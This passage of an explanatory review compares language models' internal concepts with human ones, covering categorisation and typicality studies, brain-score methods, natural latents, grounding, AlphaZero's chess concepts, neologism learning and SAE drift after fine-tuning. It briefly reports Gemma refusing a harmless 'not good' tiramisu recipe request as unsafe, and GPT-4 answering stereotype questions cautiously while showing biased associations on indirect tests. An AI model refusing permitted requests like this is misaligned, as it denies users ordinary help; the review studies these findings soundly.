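Distortion is high when a group contains dissimilar items. The weight $\beta$, which they set to 1, controls how much distortion counts toward the total, and a lower total means a better compromise.

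Suppose each activation is a single number, with robin at 0, sparrow at 1, hammer at 5 and saw at 6:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Robin and sparrow; hammer and saw | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and hammer; sparrow and saw | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |
| Each item alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best grouping puts the birds in one group and the tools in the other. In the real data, the groups that k-means found in the models' activations always had lower totals than the human categories. Shani and colleagues take this as evidence that models compress more efficiently than humans do.

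The comparison favours the models, though. K-means works by reducing distortion, the second term of the score, and both groupings are scored on the model's own vectors, which k-means also uses to form its clusters. These clusters will almost always score better than categories based on a different measure of similarity. People could therefore be just as efficient as the models but score worse because they measure similarity differently. A fairer test would also score both groupings on distances derived from people's similarity judgments.

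The scores also had no clear relation to ability. Across 13 instruction-tuned models, the total score had a correlation of −0.20 with results on a broad knowledge test, which could easily be chance. The weak typicality correlations don't depend on the objective, so they hold even if the claim about efficiency is wrong.

### How one model can pass and fail

LLaMA3-70B sorted objects into human categories with 91% accuracy in one study but showed almost no sensitivity to typicality in the other. This is partly because the studies addressed different questions, but they also used different methods.

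Xu and colleagues used labelled examples to sort the objects. Their main method gives each category a prototype, roughly its average member, and assigns a new object to the category with the closest one. K-means forms groups without labels, so it can split animals by size or habitat and score lower even though that grouping is reasonable. An accuracy of 91% and an AMI of 0.55 are therefore not on the same scale.

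The activations differ too. A model like LLaMA3 reads from left to right, so when it reaches "robin" in "This is a robin", its only context is "This is a", with no indication that the question is about kinds of animal. In the description task, it has read a full definition and up to dozens of solved examples before the activation is recorded. At the input layer, many items don't have a single vector of their own. LLaMA's tokenizer splits the average item into 2.2 tokens, and Shani and colleagues average the tokens' vectors. They found no relation between tokenization and their results, but an average of word fragments is still weak evidence of what a model knows about birds.

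The typicality test also assumes that the vector for a good example of a category is close to the vector for the category's name. But the vector for "bird" may also encode properties of the word itself, such as how general or common it is. Measuring the distance to the average of the vectors for individual birds would avoid this problem. Running a typicality test on the description-based activations would be even better, because it would show whether information about typicality was missing or the method had failed to detect it.

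### What a model says when asked

Models' typicality ratings match people's more closely when the models are asked directly than when their vectors are compared. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, cite earlier work by Heyman and Heyman in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, roughly four times the figure for LLaMA3-70B's input vectors. The models and items were different, so the size of the gap isn't reliable. There are at least two plausible explanations for such a gap. The activations may contain typicality in a form that the angle between vectors doesn't capture, or the model may be reproducing what people have written, as with GPT-4's colour ratings.

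Fine-tuned models add another complication because developers have trained them to answer some questions in particular ways. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures people's associations without asking about them directly. When asked whether women are bad at management, GPT-4 replied cautiously and warned against stereotypes. But when the researchers asked it to pair the names Julia and Ben with words, it often linked Julia with "home" and "wedding" and Ben with "management" and "salary". Two ways of questioning the same model can therefore give conflicting results, even when both rely on its output.

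Xu and colleagues point out that a model may not use the concept representations in its activations when it writes ordinary text. As with probe results, researchers would have to change the activations to find out whether it does.

### Kinds of dog, and other specific categories

Most tests use broad categories, such as birds or furniture. Pedrotti and colleagues used narrower categories, asking for kinds of dog, glass or pasta. They had 365 Italian speakers list examples for 187 everyday concepts and then gave eight models the same task.

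They ranked the answers by availability, which is high when many people name an example and name it early. On average, the best model shared 24% of its top five with people, and for body parts and furnishings it shared 16%. Dogs were one of the easier cases. People's top five were labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The same model listed German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, labrador and Siberian husky, so three of the five matched. Two groups of Italians wouldn't produce identical lists either, so the model's overlap is better compared with the overlap between people than with 100%.

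Some errors were more basic. Pedrotti and colleagues checked whether each phrase appeared in a large collection of Italian text. Even for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, 18% of the examples did not. Starting from the real "five-armed candelabrum", it generated candelabra with other numbers of arms, including thirteen. It had learned how Italian forms the names of such objects and applied the pattern to objects that don't exist.

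The models did much better when they only had to recognise a category. Pedrotti and colleagues put up to ten examples given by people into a sentence of the form "… are types of dog", tried every category name in the last position, and took the name that made the sentence most probable. The models picked the right one of 187 everyday concepts 84% to 98% of the time, but the right one of 12 broader categories, such as animals or plants, only 38% to 64% of the time, even though fewer options should make the task easier. The examples often gave away the narrower answer. For example, the Italian for "Christmas tree", *abete di Natale*, contains the word for "fir" but not the one for "plant".

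In the typicality test, models had to pick which of two examples people named more readily, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was right 73% of the time for concepts with few examples and 61% for concepts with many. It did best when people named one example much more readily than the other, so it had some information about typicality, but not much about close cases.

The weak result may be partly because these models were trained on much less Italian than English. When Shani and colleagues translated their items into Italian and three other languages, larger models were better at sorting the items into categories, which was not the case in English. The match with human typicality judgments remained weak in every language.

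### Sarcasm and slang

Figurative language is a harder test, since the meaning of a phrase like "bite the bullet" doesn't follow from the meanings of its words. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had students and models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic or concerning. The sentences were conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic or Gen Z slang ("This food is gas"). Half were versions altered to remove the trait that defined their category, such as "eat the bullet" for the idiom.

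They compared the ratings in two ways. Surface similarity is the correlation between people's average ratings and the model's. For RSA, they treated each sentence's 40 ratings as a vector, measured the distance between every pair of sentences, and correlated the human distances with the model's. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, it might give sarcastic sentences the right average score for "funny" but treat two sarcastic remarks as interchangeable when people take them very differently.

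With the clearer of two prompts, GPT-4 scored 0.76 on surface similarity and 0.64 on RSA. The much smaller Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.30 and 0.19. Agreement was generally better for conventional and emotional sentences than for idioms and slang. When Bollepally and colleagues split the people into two random groups, the groups' tables correlated at 0.75 to 1.00, depending on the analysis, so disagreement between people doesn't explain all of the gap.

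They also compared three Gemma models from Google, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, and found no steady improvement with size. The largest reached 0.71 for sarcasm and 0.69 for slang, but agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The three models belong to different generations, so they differ in more than size.

Bollepally and colleagues took both of their measures from ratings that the models wrote, not from activations, though they describe the RSA result as a difference in underlying representations. They found that the models' answers match people's averages better than they match the finer pattern of people's answers. GPT-4's internal representation of sarcasm could be closer to the human one, or further from it, than its ratings suggest.

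### Predicting brain activity

Brain recordings let researchers compare models with people without relying on the words either produces. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal for each one every second or two.

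In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers predicted the brain's response from the model's activations. The usual procedure runs like this:

1. People in the scanner read or listen to a story, and the model processes the same text.
2. Researchers line up each activation with the recording a few seconds later, because blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons. Many studies include several delays, for example from 2 to 8 seconds.
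3. On part of the data, they fit a set of weights for each voxel that turns the activations into a prediction of its signal.
4. They predict the rest of the data and correlate the predictions with the real recordings. This correlation is the brain score.

A common way to fit the weights is ridge regression. If $y$ is the voxel's signal over time and each row of $X$ is an activation, the weights $w$ minimise

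$$\|y-Xw\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_2^2$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Without it, a model with thousands of numbers per activation could fit the noise in a short recording almost perfectly and then predict new data badly.

Predicting brain activity from model activations by regression is a more lenient test than RSA, because regression can use the few directions that help predict a voxel and ignore the rest. A high brain score means the activations contain information related to the brain's response, but the model and the brain may organise that information very differently.

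Xu and colleagues used the method to predict people's brain responses to photographs of objects from LLaMA3-70B's activations for written descriptions of the same objects. The predictions were better than chance across much of the visual system, particularly in areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. They even worked to some extent in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, possibly because different kinds of object tend to differ in simple visual ways. Vectors learned from people's similarity judgments added more to the predictions in V1 and its neighbour V2, as one would expect if the text left out visual detail.

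### Size and layer

If models and brains are both converging on the structure of the world, better models should predict the brain better. Some studies reviewed by López-Cardona and colleagues support this. Antonello and colleagues found that brain scores rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size raised the score by about the same amount. Two other teams also got better scores from larger models.

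Larger models usually have wider activations, though, which gives the regression more variables to predict from. Lin and colleagues controlled for width by comparing each trained model with an untrained copy of the same design. An untrained copy hasn't learned any language, but its activations still vary with the words it receives. After they subtracted the brain activity that the untrained copies could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Null calibration addresses much the same problem in comparisons between models.

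The amount of training data also seems to matter less than we would expect from the convergence argument. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, about what a child might hear, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training data improved the models' predictions of text but not their predictions of brain activity. López-Cardona and colleagues still think the evidence supports the idea that larger and more capable models match the brain better, though they accept that neither size nor skill at predicting words fully explains the match. The evidence on size looks weaker than they suggest, because the study with the most direct control for width found no benefit from greater size. Results for instruction tuning are also mixed.

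Studies agree more about which layers match best. A model's middle layers tend to predict brain activity better than its last ones. A plausible reason is that the last layers have to prepare a score for every possible next token, which the brain has no obvious need to do. Antonello and Cheng found that middle layers build up richer combinations of information during training, and predict brain activity better as they do. Shani and colleagues found a similar pattern for human categories. In OLMo-7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, the layer that best matched human categories moved from the 29th to the 23rd as training went on.

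### What else could produce a good brain score

A good brain score doesn't show which information in a language model's activations predicts the brain activity. It could be word position, which the activations contain. If the signal in a voxel builds up over a sentence, word position will predict it. Sentence length could also predict brain activity, since people may work harder on long sentences whatever they mean.

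The standard response is to measure how much each explanation adds to the prediction. Suppose word position alone explains 8% of the variation in a voxel's activity, the model's activations alone explain 9%, and the two together explain 10%. The activations then add 2 points and position adds 1. The other 7 points could be due to either, and this method can't determine which. Reporting the full 9% for the activations would make the match look far more meaningful than reporting only the 2 points they add.

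Several studies in López-Cardona and colleagues' review used a version of this method, first predicting the recordings from a simple baseline and then testing whether the model could explain what was left over. Merlin and Toneva found that GPT-2 still predicted activity in language areas after they controlled for information about individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word. Oota and colleagues found that particular linguistic properties contributed to the match. These results are good evidence that brain scores reflect more than vocabulary. But controlling for individual words doesn't necessarily remove the effects of word position or sentence length, so a study must also include those in its baseline to answer the objection.

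A related problem is that brain activity and story content both change slowly, so moments close together are similar in both. If researchers assign moments to the training and test sets at random, most test moments will have a near-copy in the training set. Testing on long unbroken stretches reduces this leakage.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) found that slow change can also inflate other measures of similarity. The study used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, on six people as they watched three hours of a television comedy. The researchers passed the recordings through 14 neural networks trained on EEG, gave captions of the scenes to language models, and compared which moments had similar representations in each network.

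The control shifted one whole sequence relative to the other, so that each kept its slow changes but the two no longer lined up. Shuffling the captions at random would have been too easy a control, because it destroys the slow changes as well as the match in content. In one comparison with a vision model, the raw similarity rose with the size of the EEG network, but so did the similarity of the shifted sequences. The larger networks had mostly become more sensitive to slow change. The similarity between the EEG networks and the language or vision models was only modestly higher than in the shifted control.

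EEG networks that better captured standard properties of the signal matched language models more closely on a global measure of similarity, but a nearest-neighbour measure showed no consistent trend. This is the reverse of the pattern Gröger and colleagues found between image and language models. With data from only six viewers and one television series, it is too early to say why.

### Which parts of human structure match

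The studies support a ranking, although they used different models and the numbers aren't on one scale:

| Aspect of human structure | Main evidence | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 91% correct with labelled examples; AMI of about 0.55 without | Good |
| Ratings on one feature, such as speed | Median correlation of 0.82; 0.95 between people | Good |
| Similarity between concepts | Odd-one-out choices 52% correct; ceiling 68% | Partial |
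| Sarcasm, idioms and slang | GPT-4's RSA score of 0.64 across all sentence types, from ratings only | Partial |
| Typicality, measured in activations | Correlations mostly below 0.2 | Poor |
| Which specific examples come to mind first | At most 24% of the top five shared | Poor |
| Brain activity | Above chance, but with an uncertain share due to simple properties | Unclear |

The entry for typicality is the most likely to change because it depends heavily on how researchers read the activations. If a better method found typicality in the same models, the main difference between human and model categories would largely disappear. For now, someone who finds a "bird" feature in a language model can reasonably expect it to separate birds from tools, but has much less reason to expect it to respond more strongly to a robin than to a penguin.

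## Why might a model's concepts match human ones, and where do they differ?

If any good learner would form the concept "bird" from experience of the world, we can expect models to have it even when nobody has compared them with people. But if concepts depend on human bodies and goals, models could differ from people on concepts nobody has tested. There are serious arguments for both views, and a few experiments offer evidence about which is right for which concepts.

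### Natural abstractions

Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, many everyday concepts are summaries that help predict distant things from nearby ones, and many different learners will find them. Temperature is an example. Almost none of the detail about the positions and speeds of individual gas molecules helps to predict what the gas is doing at the other end of its container, but the temperature does. A learner that makes such predictions therefore has a reason to track temperature, whatever the learner is made of.

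Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the idea a mathematical core. A latent variable is something a learner uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. For two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, a latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$. For someone who knows $\Lambda$, one observation gives no further information about the other.
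- **Redundancy:** $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$. Either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$. ($H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits.)

Suppose a factory fills some boxes with red marbles and others with blue marbles, all of random sizes, and someone draws two marbles from one box. We can learn the colour of the box's marbles from either one, so colour is redundant. Once we know the colour, knowing one marble's size doesn't help us predict anything about the other, so colour also mediates. Colour is therefore a natural latent, but the first marble's size isn't, because we can't learn it from the second marble.

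Now suppose Alice thinks in colours, while Bob knows only each box's serial number and what to expect from that box. They make the same predictions about the marbles. Two marbles from one box always match, and Bob can account for this only through the serial number, so each serial number must determine a colour, and a translator could turn it into "red" or "blue". More generally, Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two learners make the same predictions about two observations, and each learner's latent fully explains the connection between the observations, then a natural latent in one learner is a function of the other's latent.

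They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either marble itself as his latent, since each one trivially explains the connection. A concept that Alice can recover from any latent Bob might use must therefore be recoverable from each marble alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Suppose a tenth of the marbles in each box are the wrong colour, and red and blue boxes are equally common. Seeing one marble then reduces the uncertainty about the box's main colour from one bit to 0.47 bits, and seeing nine reduces it to about 0.005. The proofs allow for small errors like this. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Seeing another 1,000 flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result. From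 this, Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the coin's bias determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem is of limited help with language models. Some sets of observations have no natural latent. The theorem also requires the two learners to agree in their predictions about the same observations, and a model that reads text doesn't observe what a person does. Even when a translation exists, it may be very complicated. Bob's serial numbers determine the colours, but he may need a long lookup table to convert them. Nothing in his head needs to correspond to "red", so a researcher looking for a "red" feature could fail to find one.

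Wentworth and Lorell reply informally to this last point. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains the connection between the observations, so a learner with limited capacity would tend to store it rather than the serial number. This expectation is plausible for neural networks, but it isn't part of the proof. Such a summary also doesn't cover everything people mean by a word. A model could have a compact summary of what birds have in common without representing a robin as a better example than a penguin, which would fit the weak typicality results.

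### Can text alone supply meaning?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text never learns what its words refer to. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, becomes good at predicting the replies, and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to use some sticks for defence. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out a useful answer.

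The psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy made the related objection that people use words to express what they want, believe and intend to do, while a language model's words are tied mainly to patterns in text. On this view, a model could represent "knife" as similar to "fork" and still lack much of the concept, because it doesn't connect the word to wanting to cut something.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference is the wrong test. They defend conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts. We understand prime numbers and quarks through their connections to other ideas, though nobody has perceived a prime number and few people could point to a quark. Text contains many such connections. Training on much of the web also gives a model many more accounts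 of bears than the octopus had, so the model is better placed to give advice about them.

If they are right, knowing that a model learned only from text doesn't tell us whether its words have meaning. We have to look at how its internal states relate to one another. The similarity tables in the previous section would then be direct evidence about meaning, and a mismatch in typicality would be a partial difference in meaning.

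However, the relations between words may not be enough to determine what the words refer to. If "left" and "right" were swapped in every text ever written, the relations between the words would still be consistent, because the texts would describe a mirror image of our world. A learner with only those relations couldn't tell which hand "left" referred to, while a person could show which one by raising it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) places conceptual role semantics in a wider tradition in which words refer to the world as their users conceive of it. This makes the problem less serious in theory, but a person and a model would then refer to the same thing only to the extent that they conceive of it in the same way.

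Another answer is that speakers don't have to establish for themselves what their words refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that we can talk about the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived either, because we belong to a community with a history of using those names. A model that learned from the community's writing might be able to refer to things in the same way. Researchers remain divided, and in a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

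The argument from inheritance works better for the words a model writes than for the labels researchers give to its features. A model that writes "bear" may be continuing people's long history of using the word, but a direction in the model's activations has no such history. When a researcher labels that direction "bear", the label refers to bears because the researcher's word does. Only tests can show whether the feature responds to bears.

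### Ratings of smell, touch and movement

If text conveys relations well but bodily experience poorly, models should match people on some aspects of a concept and not on others. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini the same instructions as the human raters, four times each.

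The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven were non-sensorimotor, such as how exciting a word is or how easily it calls up a mental image. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the torso. For most of the non-sensorimotor dimensions, the models' average ratings correlated with people's at above 0.5. The correlations were significantly weaker for the senses and movement.

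Xu, Peng and colleagues then asked whether a model resembled individual people as closely as people resembled one another. The table counts the cases in which they found no evidence that the model did worse:

| Kind of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 accounts for 13 of the 22 successes, including every one for the senses and movement. In the representational similarity analysis, the OpenAI models' agreement with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor ratings, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the Google models, agreement was more than 0.2 lower for both. The gap for movement is therefore more consistent across developers, while the evidence that models lack sensory knowledge depends a good deal on the model.

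Training on images seems to bring a model's concepts closer to human ones. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from pictures as well as text, matched people better on visual dimensions than text-only models did. They also matched people better on touch, perhaps because a picture of sandpaper carries some information about how it feels. This supports a limited form of the grounding objection, since adding a sense reduced the gap. But GPT-4 and Gemini were also newer than the text-only models, so they probably had other advantages.

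Defenders of learning from text can point to people born with little or no sight. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite studies in which these people represent and respond to colour concepts much as sighted people do, though they may also draw on touch and other senses. A weak match between models and humans on movement could also arise because people rarely write down what everyone already knows, such as roughly what the torso does when we bend to smell a flower.

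All four models are several generations old, and the comparison used ratings the models generated, not their activations. Within those limits, the result suggests that a feature label such as "words that people find exciting" probably describes much the same concept in the model as in people. A label such as "things people do with their feet" needs more checking, because the model may have learned which words appear near "kick" and "walk" without grouping actions the way people do.

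### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A cook and a birdwatcher sort birds differently because they have different goals. A machine with unfamiliar goals might sort the world in ways that suit no human purpose. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is a good test case because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so any concepts it shares with chess players can't have come from imitating them.

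AlphaZero shares many human chess concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) used probes to predict these concepts from the program's activations, and many of the predictions were accurate. A method that searched the activations without human labels also found several factors that people could interpret. This is some of the best evidence for natural abstractions, although chess is a favourable case because AlphaZero and human players follow the same rules and play to win.

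The program also plays better than any human, so it may have concepts that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for some and tried to teach them to grandmasters. The method had four stages:

1. **Find a direction.** AlphaZero considers many possible continuations before it moves. The researchers searched for a direction in its activations that separated the continuations it preferred from worse ones, using as few of the activation's numbers as possible.
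2. **Test whether it can be taught.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't yet play the relevant moves, and trained it on positions that illustrated the candidate concept. They kept the concept only if this student then played more like the finished program in new positions.
3. **Test whether it is new.** They compared activations from AlphaZero's own games with activations from human games, and kept concepts that patterns from the program's games could reconstruct better.
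4. **Teach people.** Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves for them, and then tried new positions.

All four grandmasters improved, and Schut and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version of the work in 2025. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from machines, but four players are too few for precise conclusions, and some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier positions in the last round. The second stage also removed any concept that a student network failed to learn. AlphaZero may have other concepts that are much harder to teach, and the experiment was not designed to find them.

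The players received a set of positions with good moves, not a definition. A commentator could say that AlphaZero gives up material for a better position. That might be true of many of the moves, but it would also be true of many human sacrifices, so a player couldn't use it to decide when to sacrifice as AlphaZero does. If a language model has a concept that people lack, a description of it in existing words could likewise be correct but too broad to predict what the model does.

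### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) think this problem is general. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, they argue that people and machines need neologisms, or new words, for the concepts they don't share. Chess players, for example, use "fork" and "pin" with each other in place of long explanations, and can combine these words with the rest of the language. A good new word would be specific enough to be informative but general enough to use often.

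They also hope that new words will help researchers avoid wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. A separate name for the machine's version would remind researchers that it probably differs from the human concept in ways they have yet to discover.

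Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim defend the new words against two objections. The first is that the words will soon be unnecessary, because larger models keep getting closer to human understanding. They answer that machines on course to surpass people will have more concepts that we lack. The second is that existing words are enough, since a long description can express anything a new word could. They accept that this may be true, but point out how awkward it would be to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. This reply shows only that new words are convenient, whereas the paper's title suggests that understanding is impossible without them.

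One of their experiments shows how misleading a familiar word can be. They had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word to stand for whatever distinguished the highest-scoring answers from the lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the answer was effusive. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, Gemma refused to help, saying the recipe might be unsafe. Gemma had often given its lowest scores to refusals, so "bad" in this sense partly meant declining to answer. Its own scores differed only modestly, at 3.8 out of 5 for the first kind of request and 3.2 for the second.

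### How to teach a model a new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed the method further. The model's vocabulary gains one new token, which I will call "zib", with a starting vector copied from a neutral word such as "accurate" or "single". The researchers add "Give me a zib answer" to a question and pair it with an answer that shows the concept they have in mind, for example one that flatters the user. Training then adjusts the vector for "zib" and nothing else. In its simplest form, it minimises

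$$\min_{e}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x;\,e)\right]$$

where $e$ is the new vector, $x$ the question with "zib" in it, $y$ the desired answer, and $\theta$ the rest of the model, which stays fixed. They got better results from a version that also pushes the model away from its usual answer. Because everything else is frozen, the model behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the new word.

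Researchers trained a made-up word for each of seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples per word, and then asked the model what the words meant. The model had seen only example answers, not definitions. Sometimes they asked it for synonyms. Other times they asked it twelve open questions, such as what "zib" responses are like, and had a stronger model condense the replies into one instruction.

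A definition that sounds right could still be an invention, so they checked it by putting it in the prompt in place of "zib". They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour $b$ and the training examples $t$ that the definition closes:

$$\text{score}=\frac{x-b}{t-b}$$

For a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. Asking for "a lack answer" brought Gemma's average down to 15.8, closing 27.1 of the 41.7-sentence gap, for a score of 65%. The same request reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on models but make little sense to people.

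| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions did well on average, so a description in ordinary English can capture much of what a new word does. But a high score doesn't prove that the description is accurate. The definition for wrong answers included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters, and it scored 127% because it produced even worse answers than the training examples.

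The synonyms also seem to reflect the vectors the words started from more than what the words had come to mean. The word for wrong answers started from the vector for "single", and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Training the same concept from several starting words would show how much of each list depends on the starting word.

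"Lack" is the most awkward case for descriptions in existing words, because the model responds to the word consistently but not in the sense people give it. The usual worry is instead that a model has a concept we have no word for. Someone who found "lack" in a model's description of its own behaviour would take it to mean that something was missing, not "be brief". Plug-in evaluation can catch this if researchers look at how the word changes the output, but a reader who sees only the description has no warning.

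People already had words for all seven of these concepts, so researchers could tell when a definition was wrong. A harder test used a less human concept: answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than its usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given a new word for them, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. People can now ask for these answers with a single word, but still can't say what the answers have in common.

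## What does fine-tuning do to the meaning of a model's internal features?

Training a single new word leaves the rest of a model frozen, so researchers' existing labels for its features stay as accurate as they were. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights that compute the activations and can affect those labels in several ways.

### What can happen to a labelled feature

Take the "polite request" feature from the customer-service example. Fine-tuning could do any of these things to it:

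| Change | What happens inside the model | What happens to the old label |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | The feature responds to the same polite requests, but more strongly | Still correct, though an old cut-off for "polite" may now be too low |
| Reused | The feature responds to threats to cancel | Wrong, with no outward sign of it |
| Rotated | The model represents politeness along a somewhat different direction | Roughly correct after a small rotation, useless after a large one |
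| Lost | No direction tracks politeness any more | Refers to nothing |
| Joined by a new feature | "Customer about to leave" gets a direction of its own | Still correct, but the list of labels is incomplete |

If fine-tuning rotates the direction by an angle $\theta$, a measurement along the old direction captures $\cos\theta$ of the difference between polite and curt messages. That is 87% at 30°, 50% at 60° and nothing at 90°.

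It is harder to establish that fine-tuning removes features. *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution* reports that most ways of fine-tuning a whole model greatly reduce its ability to recognise concepts outside the new task, an effect it calls concept forgetting. But a model that fails to recognise a concept may still represent it and no longer use that information.

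### Old dictionaries on new models

If fine-tuning replaced most of a base model's features, an SAE trained on the base model would poorly reconstruct the activations of the fine-tuned chat model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model usually reconstructs the chat model's activations well. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites a test by Kissane and colleagues on Mistral-7B. The chat model kept 98.85% of its ability to predict text when its activations were replaced by the base SAE's reconstructions, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The exception was the first version of Gemma 2B, where the base SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

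Galichin and colleagues separated the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of unfamiliar text. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each, and measured how much of the variation in the activations the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Switching the base model's input from pre-training text to chat text increased the unexplained share by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2% to 3%. The Qwen models showed almost no deterioration, probably because their pre-training already included a lot of conversation.

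A good average can hide a poor fit where it matters. Chat models have a "refusal direction", which separates harmful requests from harmless ones and largely controls whether the model refuses. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs trained on a base Gemma model with versions that the researchers trained further on chat data. The two kinds had similar effects on text prediction, but the base SAEs rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, against 0.98 for the chat versions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

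*Gemma Scope* (2024), released with a large set of open SAEs for Gemma 2, offers a possible explanation. Fine-tuning may mostly change the weight of old features while adding a few chat-specific ones that matter little for predicting the next token. An SAE trained on the base model would then miss the new features without harming the predictions much.

None of this shows that the old labels still apply. An SAE can rebuild an activation from any combination of its features, so a good reconstruction shows only that the old directions can still be combined to approximate the model's activations. For example, the SAE for the customer-service model could accurately reconstruct the activation for "Cancel it. Now." using the feature labeled "polite request".

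### How much do features drift?

To test whether the same features are active before and after fine-tuning, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of ordinary text through each base model and its chat version. They kept only the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total depending on the layer, and calculated two ratios for them.

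The explained ratio compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations:

$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\,\mathrm{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\,x_{\text{base}})}$$

MSE is the average squared difference. A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the old dictionary captures at least part of what fine-tuning changed. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

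The intersection ratio is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in either:

$$\mathrm{IR}=\frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The Jaccard similarity between the two models' sets of active features on the same token ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. These SAEs keep 100 features active at a time, so the models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues take this as support for their view that fine-tuning repurposes old features.

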